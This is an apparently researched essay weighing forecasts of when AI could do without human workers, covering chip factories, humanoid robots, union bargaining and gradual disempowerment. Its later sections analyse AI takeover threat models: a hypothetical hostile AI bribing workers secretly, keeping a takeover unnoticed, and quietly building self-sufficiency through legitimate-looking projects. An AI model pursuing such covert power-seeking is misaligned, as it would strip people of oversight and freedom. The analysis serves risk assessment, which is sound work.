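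Cotra's first reply to Lee is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work. Chip makers have begun to do something similar. SK hynix is feeding its engineers' judgements into its software, and TSMC is turning years of manufacturing experience into standard procedures on its computer systems. TSMC also uses smart wearable devices so that people in different places can work together, and these could record how an expert solves a problem. This is still far from an AI system that can do the job, but the experts are alive and available, and chip makers have a reason to record what they know.

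Her second reply, that AI will learn fast enough to work out the missing knowledge for itself, is less convincing for chips, because some experiments are slow however clever the experimenter is. If a wafer takes three months to go through the factory, 20 full trials in sequence take five years and 100 take 25 years. An AI system could avoid much of the waiting by testing single steps, running trials in parallel and simulating the rest. It would have to wait for full trials only to study faults that appear in finished chips.

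Lee partly anticipates the first reply, granting that by then companies may have automated much of the routine work and one AI system may hold all the information the others need. The disagreement is then about timing. Cotra's forecast requires companies to have captured the rare and obscure skills by 2036, throughout the supply chain as well as in the most profitable factories.

### TSMC's move to Arizona

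TSMC has already had to transfer its knowledge to another country. It announced its American plans in 2020 and intended to start full production in Arizona in 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled staff to install advanced equipment. It also moved the start of its second factory from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

Once the machines were in place, the Arizona factory did better than expected. Mass production began in the last quarter of 2024, and the site made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). Fortune reported that early yields, the share of chips that work, were higher than in Taiwan. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, has since said that the Arizona factory's yield is no worse than at the company's flagship plant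 in Taiwan (Reuters, cited in Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*).

So TSMC's knowledge can move out of Taiwan within a few years, but much of it moved with the people who had it. World Journal reports that the first factory relied mainly on engineers from Taiwan when production began. TrendForce puts their number at more than 1,000, on three-year postings that were nearing their end in 2026. If the figures count the same people, that is up to a third of the site's staff. Lee's thought experiment removes exactly these people, so Arizona is only weak evidence against it. Arizona is better evidence for Cotra's first reply, because it suggests that a capable learner can pick up the work in a few years while the experts are still there to teach it.

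If yields hold up after the postings end and most of the Taiwanese engineers go home, that will show that local staff have learned what those engineers knew. The local staff could still call Taiwan for help, though. Huang says TSMC will always launch its most advanced technology in Taiwan before transferring it abroad, so engineers there will already have solved many of the problems.

Some of the knowledge belongs to TSMC's Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment, which the company hopes will follow it to the United States. TSMC's early trouble finding workers may also have been partly specific to the company. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Arizona achieves production yields similar to those at its fabs* notes that Intel, which also makes chips in Arizona, never complained of a lack of skilled people there. According to World Journal, TSMC had trouble because the existing workers had mostly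 trained on older kinds of chip.

TSMC had tried making chips in America before its Arizona project. In 1996 its founder, Morris Chang, decided to set up a factory called WaferTech in Washington state with three customers, according to SemiAnalysis. Critics of the Arizona project, including Chang, still cite that early experience, when making chips in America cost 50 per cent more than in Taiwan. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) estimates that the difference is now under 10 per cent. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that moving production to America has become easier.

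### Why labour is so cheap in a chip factory

TechInsights says the difference is small because labour is less than 2 per cent of the cost of processing a wafer, while equipment is well over two-thirds. Labour therefore hardly affects the total, even though it costs roughly 200 per cent more in the United States than in Taiwan. A chip maker that replaced every worker in the factory with a free robot would save less than 2 per cent.

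That figure leaves out much of what a chip company pays its staff. TSMC's pay and benefits average about $136,000 per employee, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. For 90,557 employees, that is about $12.3 billion, or a tenth of TSMC's revenue. But the total includes bonuses and profit sharing, and it covers researchers, managers and sales staff as well as technicians, so replacing technicians with robots would save only a small part of it.

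Getting more wafers out of the same machines could save more than removing all the workers. If software that predicted breakdowns let the equipment process 5 per cent more wafers, the equipment cost per wafer would fall by almost 5 per cent. Because equipment makes up two-thirds of the total cost, that alone would save about 3 per cent. If TSMC could also sell the extra chips at current prices, its revenue would rise by roughly $6 billion a year, equal to about half its payroll.

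These figures suggest that Lee is mostly right to doubt that people are the bottleneck in a chip factory that is already running. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects automation to make production both faster and cheaper, and speed is the better argument. Doh Seung-yong, SK hynix's head of digital transformation, gives speed as the reason for the autonomous factory. The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026) reports his argument that new factories take so long to build and bring to full production that the company must also produce more in its existing ones.

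### Where people do limit output

People are a much tighter limit on building new chip factories. Huang named the number of available construction workers and the infrastructure as physical constraints on the expansion in Arizona. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC has also had trouble getting visas for staff from abroad. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that after five years of construction, the first factory is raising its output, the second was due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027, and work has begun on the site of the fourth. The second factory isn't due to start mass production until the second half of 2027, so installing and adjusting the equipment will take most of a year after the building is finished.

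The first factory took more than three years from the start of construction to mass production. The dates in Cotra's forecast leave about five years for the roll-out, which at that pace is enough for only one generation of new factories. Unless robots build much faster than people, most of the automation would have to go into existing factories, as SK hynix intends.

Money is less of a problem than finding workers. SiliconANGLE's *SK hynix approves $38B+ investment in two new memory fabs* (2026) reports that the company's board approved two new factories in August for about $38.3 billion, including one that will cost $25 billion. If a company expects a return of 10 per cent a year, leaving a finished $25 billion factory idle for a year costs it $2.5 billion. That would pay 25,000 extra workers $100,000 each for the year, if the company could find them.

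The chip industry may not find the workers it needs, at least in the United States. A study by McKinsey, the industry group SEMI and the National Science Foundation projects that the American chip industry will be short of up to 157,000 skilled workers by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *Growing shortage of high-skilled workers threatens US chip manufacturing revival* (2026). That is well over TSMC's entire workforce. Nearly three-quarters of employers already have serious difficulty hiring engineers, and only about 3 per cent of American engineering students go into the industry. Most prefer better-paid software jobs. If AI took over many of those jobs, some engineers might turn to chip making, which would ease the shortage and reduce the pressure to automate.

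For less specialised jobs, training seems to be in shorter supply than willing people. World Journal reports that Maricopa's community colleges have trained 900 people in a short semiconductor course since 2022, and that another 4,000 qualified applicants are waiting for a place. An AI system that could teach or guide beginners would help long before robots could replace them.

Data centres face a similar shortage in the building trades. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists skilled labour as one constraint on AI growth in the United States.

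The incentive to automate is therefore strongest in construction and installation, where a missing worker can hold up billions of dollars' worth of equipment. This is also some of the hardest work for robots, which makes Cotra's timetable harder to meet. The building changes every day, the cables bend, and a pipefitter may do a particular job only once. A robot that needed four months to learn its task, like the first one on AgiBot's tablet line, would often not be ready before the work was finished. For now, companies are trying to find more people. In April 2025, Google announced a $10 million grant to train electricians.

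## Dated forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to sustain itself by early 2036, while Lee's median date is 2076. These forecasts conflict because they concern the same event. Many other dates for AI and robots concern something much easier, such as one good demonstration or a product going on sale. Lee could accept several of those dates without changing his own forecast.

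Some of the confusion comes from the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In January 2026, after the writer Dean Ball called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI, Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence and asked for clearer milestones. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", which could include mining and plumbing. Wikipedia's definition covers only cognitive tasks, so an AI system could meet it without doing any physical work.

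### One model car

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has a question about when someone will announce the first "general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the conditions. A single AI system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions, and solve programming problems. It must also control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people.

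The robot may use any suitable hardware and needs to succeed only once, so a system that failed 49 times before building the car would pass. Such a robot would be too unreliable to work a shift unsupervised. The task still requires fine finger work, where GPT-6 Astra did worst in simulation.

The median date moved 31 months closer in a year. In October 2025 it was June 2033, according to a list beside a related question from Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user. It had moved to September 2032 by March 2026 and to November 2030 by late October. The forecasters are still very unsure, with the middle half of their probability running from March 2028 to October 2036. Their median for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot, is September 2027.

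Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market with the same conditions, gave an average date of 2036 in April 2026. Metaculus's date at about the same time was four years earlier, but it was a median, which a small chance of a very late date affects less than it affects an average. If 2030, 2032 and 2046 were equally likely, the median would be 2032 and the average 2036.

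### Forecasts for robots

Far fewer people have made forecasts about robots alone. On Metaculus, 19 people have answered *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 18 have answered *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about changing nappies, and 112 have answered *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*. The question of when American consumers can get Tesla's Optimus has 161 forecasters and is listed beside a 2024 Metaculus question on the same subject. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* is about chores.

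In the table, a dash means that the forecast comes with no special condition.

| Source | Made | Event | Forecast | Condition or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | A machine builds with LEGO as well as a kindergartner | Mar 2027 | – |
| Owens, on Tesla's plans | Oct 2026 | First Optimus deliveries to customers | 2027 | Industrial users first |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | American consumers can get an Optimus | May 2029 | – |
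| Metaculus | July 2026 | A general-purpose robot costs under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | It can learn new tasks from video |
| Manifold | Dec 2025 | Someone develops a general household robot | 49% before 2030 | It does chores very reliably |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Robots on sale can build a personal computer | Aug 2030 | No human help |
| Metaculus | Oct 2026 | First "general AI system" | Nov 2030 | One model car is enough |
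| Epoch AI | 2026 | Makers produce 1.5–3 million humanoids a year | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Demand jumps at end of 2027, and people run the factories |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | A reliable, general household robot | Aug 2032 | – |
| Cotra | Jan 2026 | AI could sustain itself without people | More likely than not by early 2036 | AI gets much better at learning |
| Brooks | Jan 2026 | Robot hands in use are still far worse than human ones | Beyond 2036 | – |
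| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | A robot on sale can change a nappy | July 2041 | Safely, reliably and unassisted |
| Lee | 2026 | AI could sustain itself without people | Median 2076 | Working machines spread slowly |

Forecasters expect robots to build computers 11 years before they change nappies. Both groups of forecasters are tiny, but the order makes sense. A computer's parts are rigid and standard, while a baby wriggles and could be hurt by a mistake. Much of the work in the AI supply chain is closer to building computers, though repairs in an old power station may be somewhere in between.

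The few forecasts recorded at more than one date suggest growing confidence in cheap robots but not in reliable ones. The chance of a robot under $20,000 that learns from video was 45 per cent in October 2025, according to a list beside Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), and had risen to 74 per cent by the following July. On Manifold, the chance of a reliable household robot before 2030 fell from 67 per cent in January 2025 to 49 per cent in December. Part of that fall comes from the approaching deadline, since with the same chance of success each year, 67 per cent over five years becomes just under 60 per cent over four. The rest looks like growing pessimism, though the December forecast came before robots' test scores rose quickly in 2026.

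Metaculus forecasters don't seem to expect an industrial explosion soon after AGI either. The median forecast from a group of 35 is that the world economy will be growing by 7.4 per cent a year five years after AGI. At that rate, it would double in about ten years, compared with Forethought's estimate of one to a few years once machines can do all physical work. Both forecasts could be right if robots lag well behind AGI.

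### Company targets

In March 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla's staff that he hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and around 50,000 in 2026. Tesla hasn't published its output, but the market researchers' counts make those numbers look unlikely. The counts imply that all makers outside China together shipped about 3,600 humanoids in 2025 and at most about 1,250 in the first half of 2026. They may leave out robots that Tesla kept for itself. Even so, Tesla didn't begin early production on its Fremont line until October 2026, and 50,000 robots would be nearly as many as all makers worldwide were likely to ship that year.

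Musk's next target was to sell Optimus to the public by the end of 2027. In October 2026, Owens reported that Tesla still planned to start customer shipments in 2027, but for industrial uses at first. The median Metaculus forecast for sales to consumers was already a year and a half later than Musk's date.

Brooks mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who predicts robots in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so that would take about 13 million robots. Twenty-three forecasters on Metaculus expected in October 2025 that companies would sell about 3.5 million domestic humanoids worldwide before 2031.

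Robot makers in China have a better record on production. In 2023 China's industry ministry called for batch production of humanoids by 2025, and companies achieved it. But the target did not cover whether the robots would be useful.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018, and he has scored them every year since. He thinks they have held up well, though he admits he was a little too optimistic overall. He correctly predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but he didn't foresee that it would be language models.

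Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In July 2026, he settled seven of his predictions early. Six were "no earlier than" predictions, and he marked them all correct. Two of these gave 2028 as the earliest year a robot would be in use, one for helping elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and the other for carrying a parcel from a van into a house. The seventh, that there would be weekly tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, was wrong.

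A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it succeeds even if the event never happens. Of Brooks's 2018 predictions about robots, only the one about dexterous hands has a latest date, 2040. His record therefore shows that he was right to expect delays, but it gives little evidence of how long they will last. He also judges his own predictions, which matters when a term such as "dexterous" is vague. For example, a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom is already on sale, but he evidently doesn't count it as dexterous.

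His claims about existing robots have been less reliable. In January 2026 he wrote that the robots built by humanoid companies had demonstrated no practical work, ran for minutes on a battery and couldn't recharge themselves. By then, Figure's robot had spent months loading parts at BMW, according to both companies, and UBTECH had a humanoid that changed its own battery.

### Forecasts that were too slow

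Benjie Holson, who set the 15 household challenges that Brooks likes, expected robots to take a year or a year and a half to complete the hardest. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months of Holson posting them in September 2025. Holson had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. The company used only cameras, including some on the robot's wrists that showed the fingertips and the bread giving way under pressure. For these tasks at least, video gave the robot more information about force than Brooks's argument would suggest.

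Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, or about 2032 at the earliest. He hasn't shortened his estimate further because a different table, lamp or sock might still make the robot fail, and each step towards handling such changes seems to take ten times as much data. He points out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

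In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would match people at particular tasks, and their answers can be used to compare forecasts for physical and intellectual work.

| Task | Median forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | about 2022 | No robot has clearly done it |
| Assembling any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | about 2025 | No robot has clearly done it |
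| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | about 2028 | A robot had the speed by April 2026 |
| Matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2050 | An AI model had the score by 2025 |

The robot that won the Beijing half-marathon averaged just under 12 minutes for each 5 kilometres, faster than the human record for a single 5-kilometre race. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, on which the best student scored 90. The researchers' forecasts were therefore about 25 years too late for mathematics, slightly too late for running and too early for handling objects.

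Software forecasts can also overestimate the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI progress in 2025 was roughly two-thirds as fast as in *AI 2027*. Nobody can yet check that scenario's robot forecasts, because in the scenario the robot economy begins only after superintelligence arrives in late 2027.

### How much the slow record should count

Faster progress in software should help robots to some extent. Robot policies are now built on the same kind of models as chatbots, and a company can send an improved policy to thousands of robots overnight. The quick success on Holson's challenges and GPT-6 Astra's sudden improvement suggest that robots may succeed in demonstrations sooner than forecast, as AI did in mathematics.

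Brooks argues that people often confuse the speed of research with the speed of adoption. Adoption can be slow even for software. Work on Linux, a free operating system, began in 1991, and within five years every computer science graduate student had heard of it, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. A new robot also needs gears, a factory and long wear tests, and high scores on mathematics problems are almost no help in predicting how fast those will come.

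The slow history of robotics counts mainly against Cotra's premise that manufacturers can put enough machines to work within a few years. It counts less against her forecast that robots will learn much faster, because she expects the big improvement to come after AI has automated research. She and Lee would both have predicted roughly this slow progress before 2026.

We could plausibly learn more about whether Cotra or Lee is right from the next three years than from the last thirty. To illustrate with made-up percentages, suppose someone starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right. They judge that robots had a 60 per cent chance of spreading this slowly so far if Cotra is right, and a 90 per cent chance if Lee is. Their confidence in Cotra should then fall from 50 to 40 per cent. If companies are still making fewer than 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2029, which has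 a 10 per cent chance if Cotra is right and a 50 per cent chance if Lee is, that confidence should fall to about 12 per cent.

### What to watch from 2027 to 2029

Cotra, Lee and Brooks have each said what they are watching. The table's figure of a million grasps is Pei's estimate of what industry needs, and its figure of 200,000 humanoids a year is Epoch AI's assumption for the end of 2027.

| Observation | Who is watching it | Would point to earlier dates | Would point to later dates |
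|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Cotra, Brooks | Hands improve steadily, last a million grasps and find objects they can't see | Nobody can build a great hand even for $100 million |
| Humanoid output | Cotra, Lee | Output climbs well past 200,000 a year, even if the robots are mediocre | Output stalls once showrooms and theme parks have enough |
| Cost and repair | Lee | Cheap robots run for months and are easy to fix | Robots keep going back to the factory |
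| Robot control | Cotra | Robots handle new objects and places without retraining | Little improvement on 2026 |
| Automation of the AI supply chain | Cotra | Machines take over more tasks in mines, chip factories and power stations | People still do the same share of the work |

Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck in robot control to be the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, and advises against assuming that a robot has this ability unless a demonstration shows it. It considers speed less important, although robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people.

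Cotra and Lee disagree about whether today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of a trend that can be extrapolated, so output figures alone won't settle the argument.

Cotra and Lee could both read the same evidence as support for their own forecasts. Suppose that by 2029 specialised machines have taken over a lot of work in chip factories and power stations, but companies still make few humanoids. Cotra would see the automation she predicted, while Lee would see machines doing 95 to 99 per cent of each job and people doing the rest, as he predicted. To tell who was right, we would have to know whether the number of people needed for each chip was still falling, and whether machines had begun to take over the last few per cent.

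## What changes for people if AI needs them less

As Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence, an AI that still needs people can't survive human extinction, but it could take power. People's work may therefore protect them from extinction but not from losing their freedom. It also gives them bargaining power with employers and governments. Both the protection and the bargaining power would weaken as robots improved, while people came to rely more on them.

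### How many people are enough

Cotra says it really matters for judging the risk of a takeover whether AI needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a hostile AI secretly offers $1 million to each worker it needs, and each worker has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the offer.

| Workers needed | Chance that nobody reports it | Cost of the bribes |
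|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 37% | $1 billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 million | practically none | $1 trillion |

Real workers would influence one another, and people under guard might have no way to report anything. The example also assumes that the workers know whom they are helping. Most people who sustain AI today don't work for an AI company. A power-station engineer works for a utility, and would probably keep working there if a hostile AI gained control of the companies that buy the electricity. An AI could keep millions of people at work by leaving their employers and wages alone. Needing many workers makes a secret plot difficult, but does much less to prevent a takeover that most people don't notice or feel unable to resist.

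In a discussion with Cotra, Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece. Refusal would work only if enough people refused together or if those who refused were hard to replace.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that needs people has a reason to keep enough workers alive and fit to work, but not to let them vote, choose their jobs or leave. Slave owners needed their slaves but denied them these freedoms. Such an AI would also not need everyone. Even 80 million essential workers would be only about 1 per cent of humanity, though they would need farmers, doctors and teachers.

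Needing people would also give a hostile AI a reason to end that dependence. Cotra suggests asking how such an AI would try to become self-sufficient, and watching for signs of it. Those signs could be hard to spot, because the AI could help with projects that companies already want, such as the autonomous factories Samsung and SK hynix plan for 2030. Cotra also warns against waiting until AI is obviously self-sufficient before putting safety measures in place.

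### What Hyundai's workers won

Workers at Hyundai Motor in South Korea have already used their bargaining power against humanoid robots. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid Atlas, and plans to use it at a plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. In January 2026 Hyundai's union vowed to keep every robot off the factory floor until the company reached an agreement with the union. The Korea Herald's *Hyundai Motor’s humanoid push meets labor wall* calls the union the first at a global carmaker to openly oppose humanoids on production lines.

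The union's main worry is cost. By its estimate, a 24-hour line needs three workers, who together cost about 300 million won a year. Industry estimates put the price of an Atlas at 200 million won and its maintenance at 14 million a year. Ignoring electricity, a robot that did the work of all three would pay for itself in a little over eight months. If it worked at a third of human speed, it would replace only one worker and take about 2.3 years to pay for itself. Chang Tai-woo, an industrial engineer at Kyonggi University, thinks replacing skilled workers on a large scale will probably take decades.

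In June, Hyundai Motor's union was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protection against Atlas robots (Lee Min-hyung, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, 2026). It also wanted 30 per cent of Hyundai's net income for bonuses (The Straits Times, *Hyundai Motor’s union reaches tentative wage deal, averting more strikes*). After several partial stoppages, it held its first full-day strike in ten years on 21 August. The strikes totalled 60 hours, and Hyundai lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales (The Korea Times, *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal*, 2026).

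Hyundai Motor's South Korean union won much more on pay than on robots. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor union approves wage deal* gives the union's estimate that the deal is worth 40.84 million won per member, or about 1.6 trillion won for its 39,638 members. The union did not get a veto over the Atlas robot. Hyundai agreed to hold further talks about employment when it rolls out new businesses, as The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026) reports. It will also hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028, equal to 1.3 per cent of the union's membership.

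Hyundai can also start where the union has no members. By October it was training Atlas at a plant in Georgia, according to The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026). Chang expects the technology to reach Korea once it has been shown to work abroad. He notes that the union fiercely opposed "smart factory" systems in 2014 and that Hyundai now uses them throughout its operations.

Other unions may not resist. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, says German unions understand the benefits of humanoids and support them. *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* (Chea, 2026) reports that Tesla has no company-wide union to negotiate with.

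Automation could strengthen some workers' bargaining position before destroying it. Suppose a car plant needs 1,000 workers, and robots take over everything except one essential step that 100 people do. A strike by those 100 would stop as many cars as a strike by all 1,000 used to. Once robots could do the last step at half speed, a strike would stop only half the cars, and once they could do it at full speed, it would stop none. But the remaining workers might use their stronger position for themselves and not for the 900 who had lost their jobs. They would also be the kind of small group that Cotra worries about.

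### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It claims that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People steer these institutions openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to function, and the paper suggests that this dependence may give people more influence than open steering does.

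Governments' need for educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order to shoot. If AI did most of the work, companies would pay less in wages, and governments would get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits. They would then have less reason to invest in their citizens or listen to them. Replacing police and soldiers with machines would also remove the people who might refuse orders.

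Robots matter most for the police and the army, because software can process tax returns but can't physically break up a protest. If Lee is right about robots, governments could automate their offices decades before they could do without police officers and soldiers. That would slow down the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, though a government could use AI surveillance to manage with far fewer of them.

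Early economic gains could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as machines start taking over tasks, then collapse before machines have taken over all of them. People could also grow richer for a long time while losing influence. In the worst case, companies run by AI would outbid people for land and energy, and some people could no longer afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

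Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose citizens can't vote their rulers out. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people in a rich state can lack political power than that they will be poor, and it suggests that a country's existing institutions matter a lot.

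Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. People notice what is happening to their society, and they organise, resist and sometimes reverse a trend. Hyundai's union acted two years before the first planned deployment, which supports his objection. But the objection has a limit, since the strike hurt Hyundai only because the company still needed the strikers. People therefore have more to bargain with if they organise early.

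### Ownership, votes and laws

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people won't need wages to have money, because they will own the companies, land and machines, and superhuman AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn an income of their own, governments can tax it at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

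About 60 per cent of American output goes to workers. If machines tripled output from 100 to 300 and all of it went to owners, a 20 per cent tax would raise 60, enough to replace every lost wage. Without growth, the tax would have to be 60 per cent.

But Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He thinks it much less likely that everyone would lose power, unless AI systems had goals their owners didn't share, because the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which AI does what its owners want and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone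 would lose out, but people who live on wages still could.

Small savers could also fall behind. If a large owner's investments grew by 10 per cent a year and a family's by 5 per cent, after 50 years each dollar the family had invested would be worth about a tenth as much as each of the owner's.

The right to vote doesn't depend on wages or wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It suggests taxing AI systems and giving the money to people who lose their jobs. These taxes may also discourage work less than taxes on people do, because AIs may not prefer leisure to work.

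This reply works only if voting power stays with people and governments still obey election results when nobody can force them to. The first condition fails in one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where robots become legal persons and humans end up a minority of the electorate.

Laws already protect people whose work nobody needs. Retired people live on pensions and investments, and the courts uphold their property rights. But other people still staff the courts and the police, and politicians compete for retirees' votes. This is encouraging evidence that people can keep their rights after they stop working, but we can't infer from it what would happen if nearly everyone stopped at once.

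Kulveit and colleagues add that if redistribution provided most people's income, the government would have power over them, and they would no longer have power over it as taxpayers. Davidson thinks a gradual problem would leave time to respond, perhaps with help from AI. There may be time, but people will have less bargaining power the longer they wait. *Position* therefore recommends that governments pass a token tax while they still have a reason to.

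### When people can no longer do the work

People who supervise machines get little practice at the work the machines do. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators are less prepared to handle exceptions when automation does the routine work. Endsley and Kiris reported in 1995 that operators who no longer did a task by hand found it harder to spot errors and step in. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, cites both papers but says there is little good research on skills lost to the latest AI. The older results are a reason to expect a problem with robots, but we can't tell from them how large it would be.

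Skills can also disappear because nobody learns them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and workers will stop investing in training for a job once they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines can't do it yet. Suppose an electricity company has 1,000 repair workers, stops hiring, and loses 4 per cent of the remaining workers each year. It would have about 660 after ten years and 440 after twenty. If its robots then failed, those 440 could do less than half the repairs the original 1,000 could, even if they were still in practice.

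A single bad software update could stop 1,000 identical robots at once, whereas 1,000 human workers seldom all fall ill on the same day. Waymo's difficulties during the San Francisco power cut were a mild version of this. A similar failure would be more serious among robots that help people get out of bed, because those people can't wait long. If farm robots stopped, a city would need food before a food company could train people to replace them.

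Farms already depend on machines, but people can still drive and mend most tractors. People would find it much harder to step in at a plant designed only for robots, with no stairs, lights or handles. One advantage of humanoids, which their makers seldom mention, is that they work in places built for people, so people could take over again if they still had the skills.

### Who controls the robots

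A robot can also fail because someone attacks it. Researchers took apart a G1, a humanoid made by Unitree, for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025). They found sophisticated protection but also critical weaknesses that could let the robot leak data or serve as a base for attacks on other systems. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that the G1 sent data from its sensors to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. They nonetheless call its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which is not reassuring about the others. (Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that sells robot security, and both papers concern the same model.)

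*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites two further Unitree flaws that the US government's vulnerability database listed in 2025, one of them a back door in a robot dog. A hospital or power station therefore shouldn't assume that its robots take orders only from their owner, although none of this shows that anyone has taken over a working fleet.

Buyers also depend on very few suppliers. Nearly all humanoids come from China, and two companies, AgiBot and UBTECH, shipped nearly half of the world total in the third quarter of 2026. A fault in one company's software could therefore affect a large share of all humanoids. A maker could also withhold updates or spare parts, or its government could order it to, much as China has restricted exports of magnets. Chinese makers depend on the United States in turn, because some of their robots need American-designed chips. A government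 that fears falling behind a rival in robot production might accept these risks.

### What people would gain

Keeping people in dangerous jobs so that AI still needs them would be a poor way to protect them. Hyundai wants its Atlas robot to do "repetitive, heavy, and hazardous" tasks and says its employees could then move to safer and more valuable work, according to LatestLY's *Humanoid Robots Deployment Will Bring ‘Employment Shocks’* (2026). Even if the better jobs never came, workers would be safer, because a robot can go into a mine after a blast or work beside a furnace without putting a person at risk.

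In elder care, a robot that could lift someone safely would protect carers' backs and let more people live at home. It could also help at night, when a human carer might be asleep or with someone else. Some people would prefer a machine's help with washing, while others would miss the company. The robot would have to be both strong and safe, which Brooks considers very difficult for one that walks. Data leaks would also be much more personal if the robot had cameras in a bedroom.

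Goods could become much cheaper, but only if automation went well beyond final assembly. Replacing Unitree's assemblers would hardly lower its costs, but the prices it pays for materials and parts include the wages of the people who produce them. About 60 per cent of American output goes to workers, so automating an entire supply chain could in principle cut costs by more than half. Families would benefit only if they still had an income and companies passed the savings on.

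### Measures so far

The Hyundai agreement is in force but commits the company only to talk about jobs. The taxes in *Position* and *How to Count AIs* are still proposals. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of national output and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

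Another proposal, *Automation and Political Power*, would preserve people's ability to strike and halt part of production after automation. It would also have several independent bodies pay people their share of the economy's income, so that no single bad actor could cut someone off. A law could, for instance, preserve the power to strike by requiring a human inspector to release every batch of chips. But if machines could do the inspection just as well, a government could repeal that law in a day. The power to strike would be harder to take away if production really depended on people to repair the machines, because repealing a law wouldn't change that.

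Measures against a sudden breakdown would be easier to justify, because they would help even if AI systems never had hostile goals. Hospitals and electricity companies could buy from two robot makers, insist on robots that work without the maker's servers, and have independent experts test the robots' security. They could also keep manual controls and have staff practise using them. One day of practice a month would take about 5 per cent of a worker's time.
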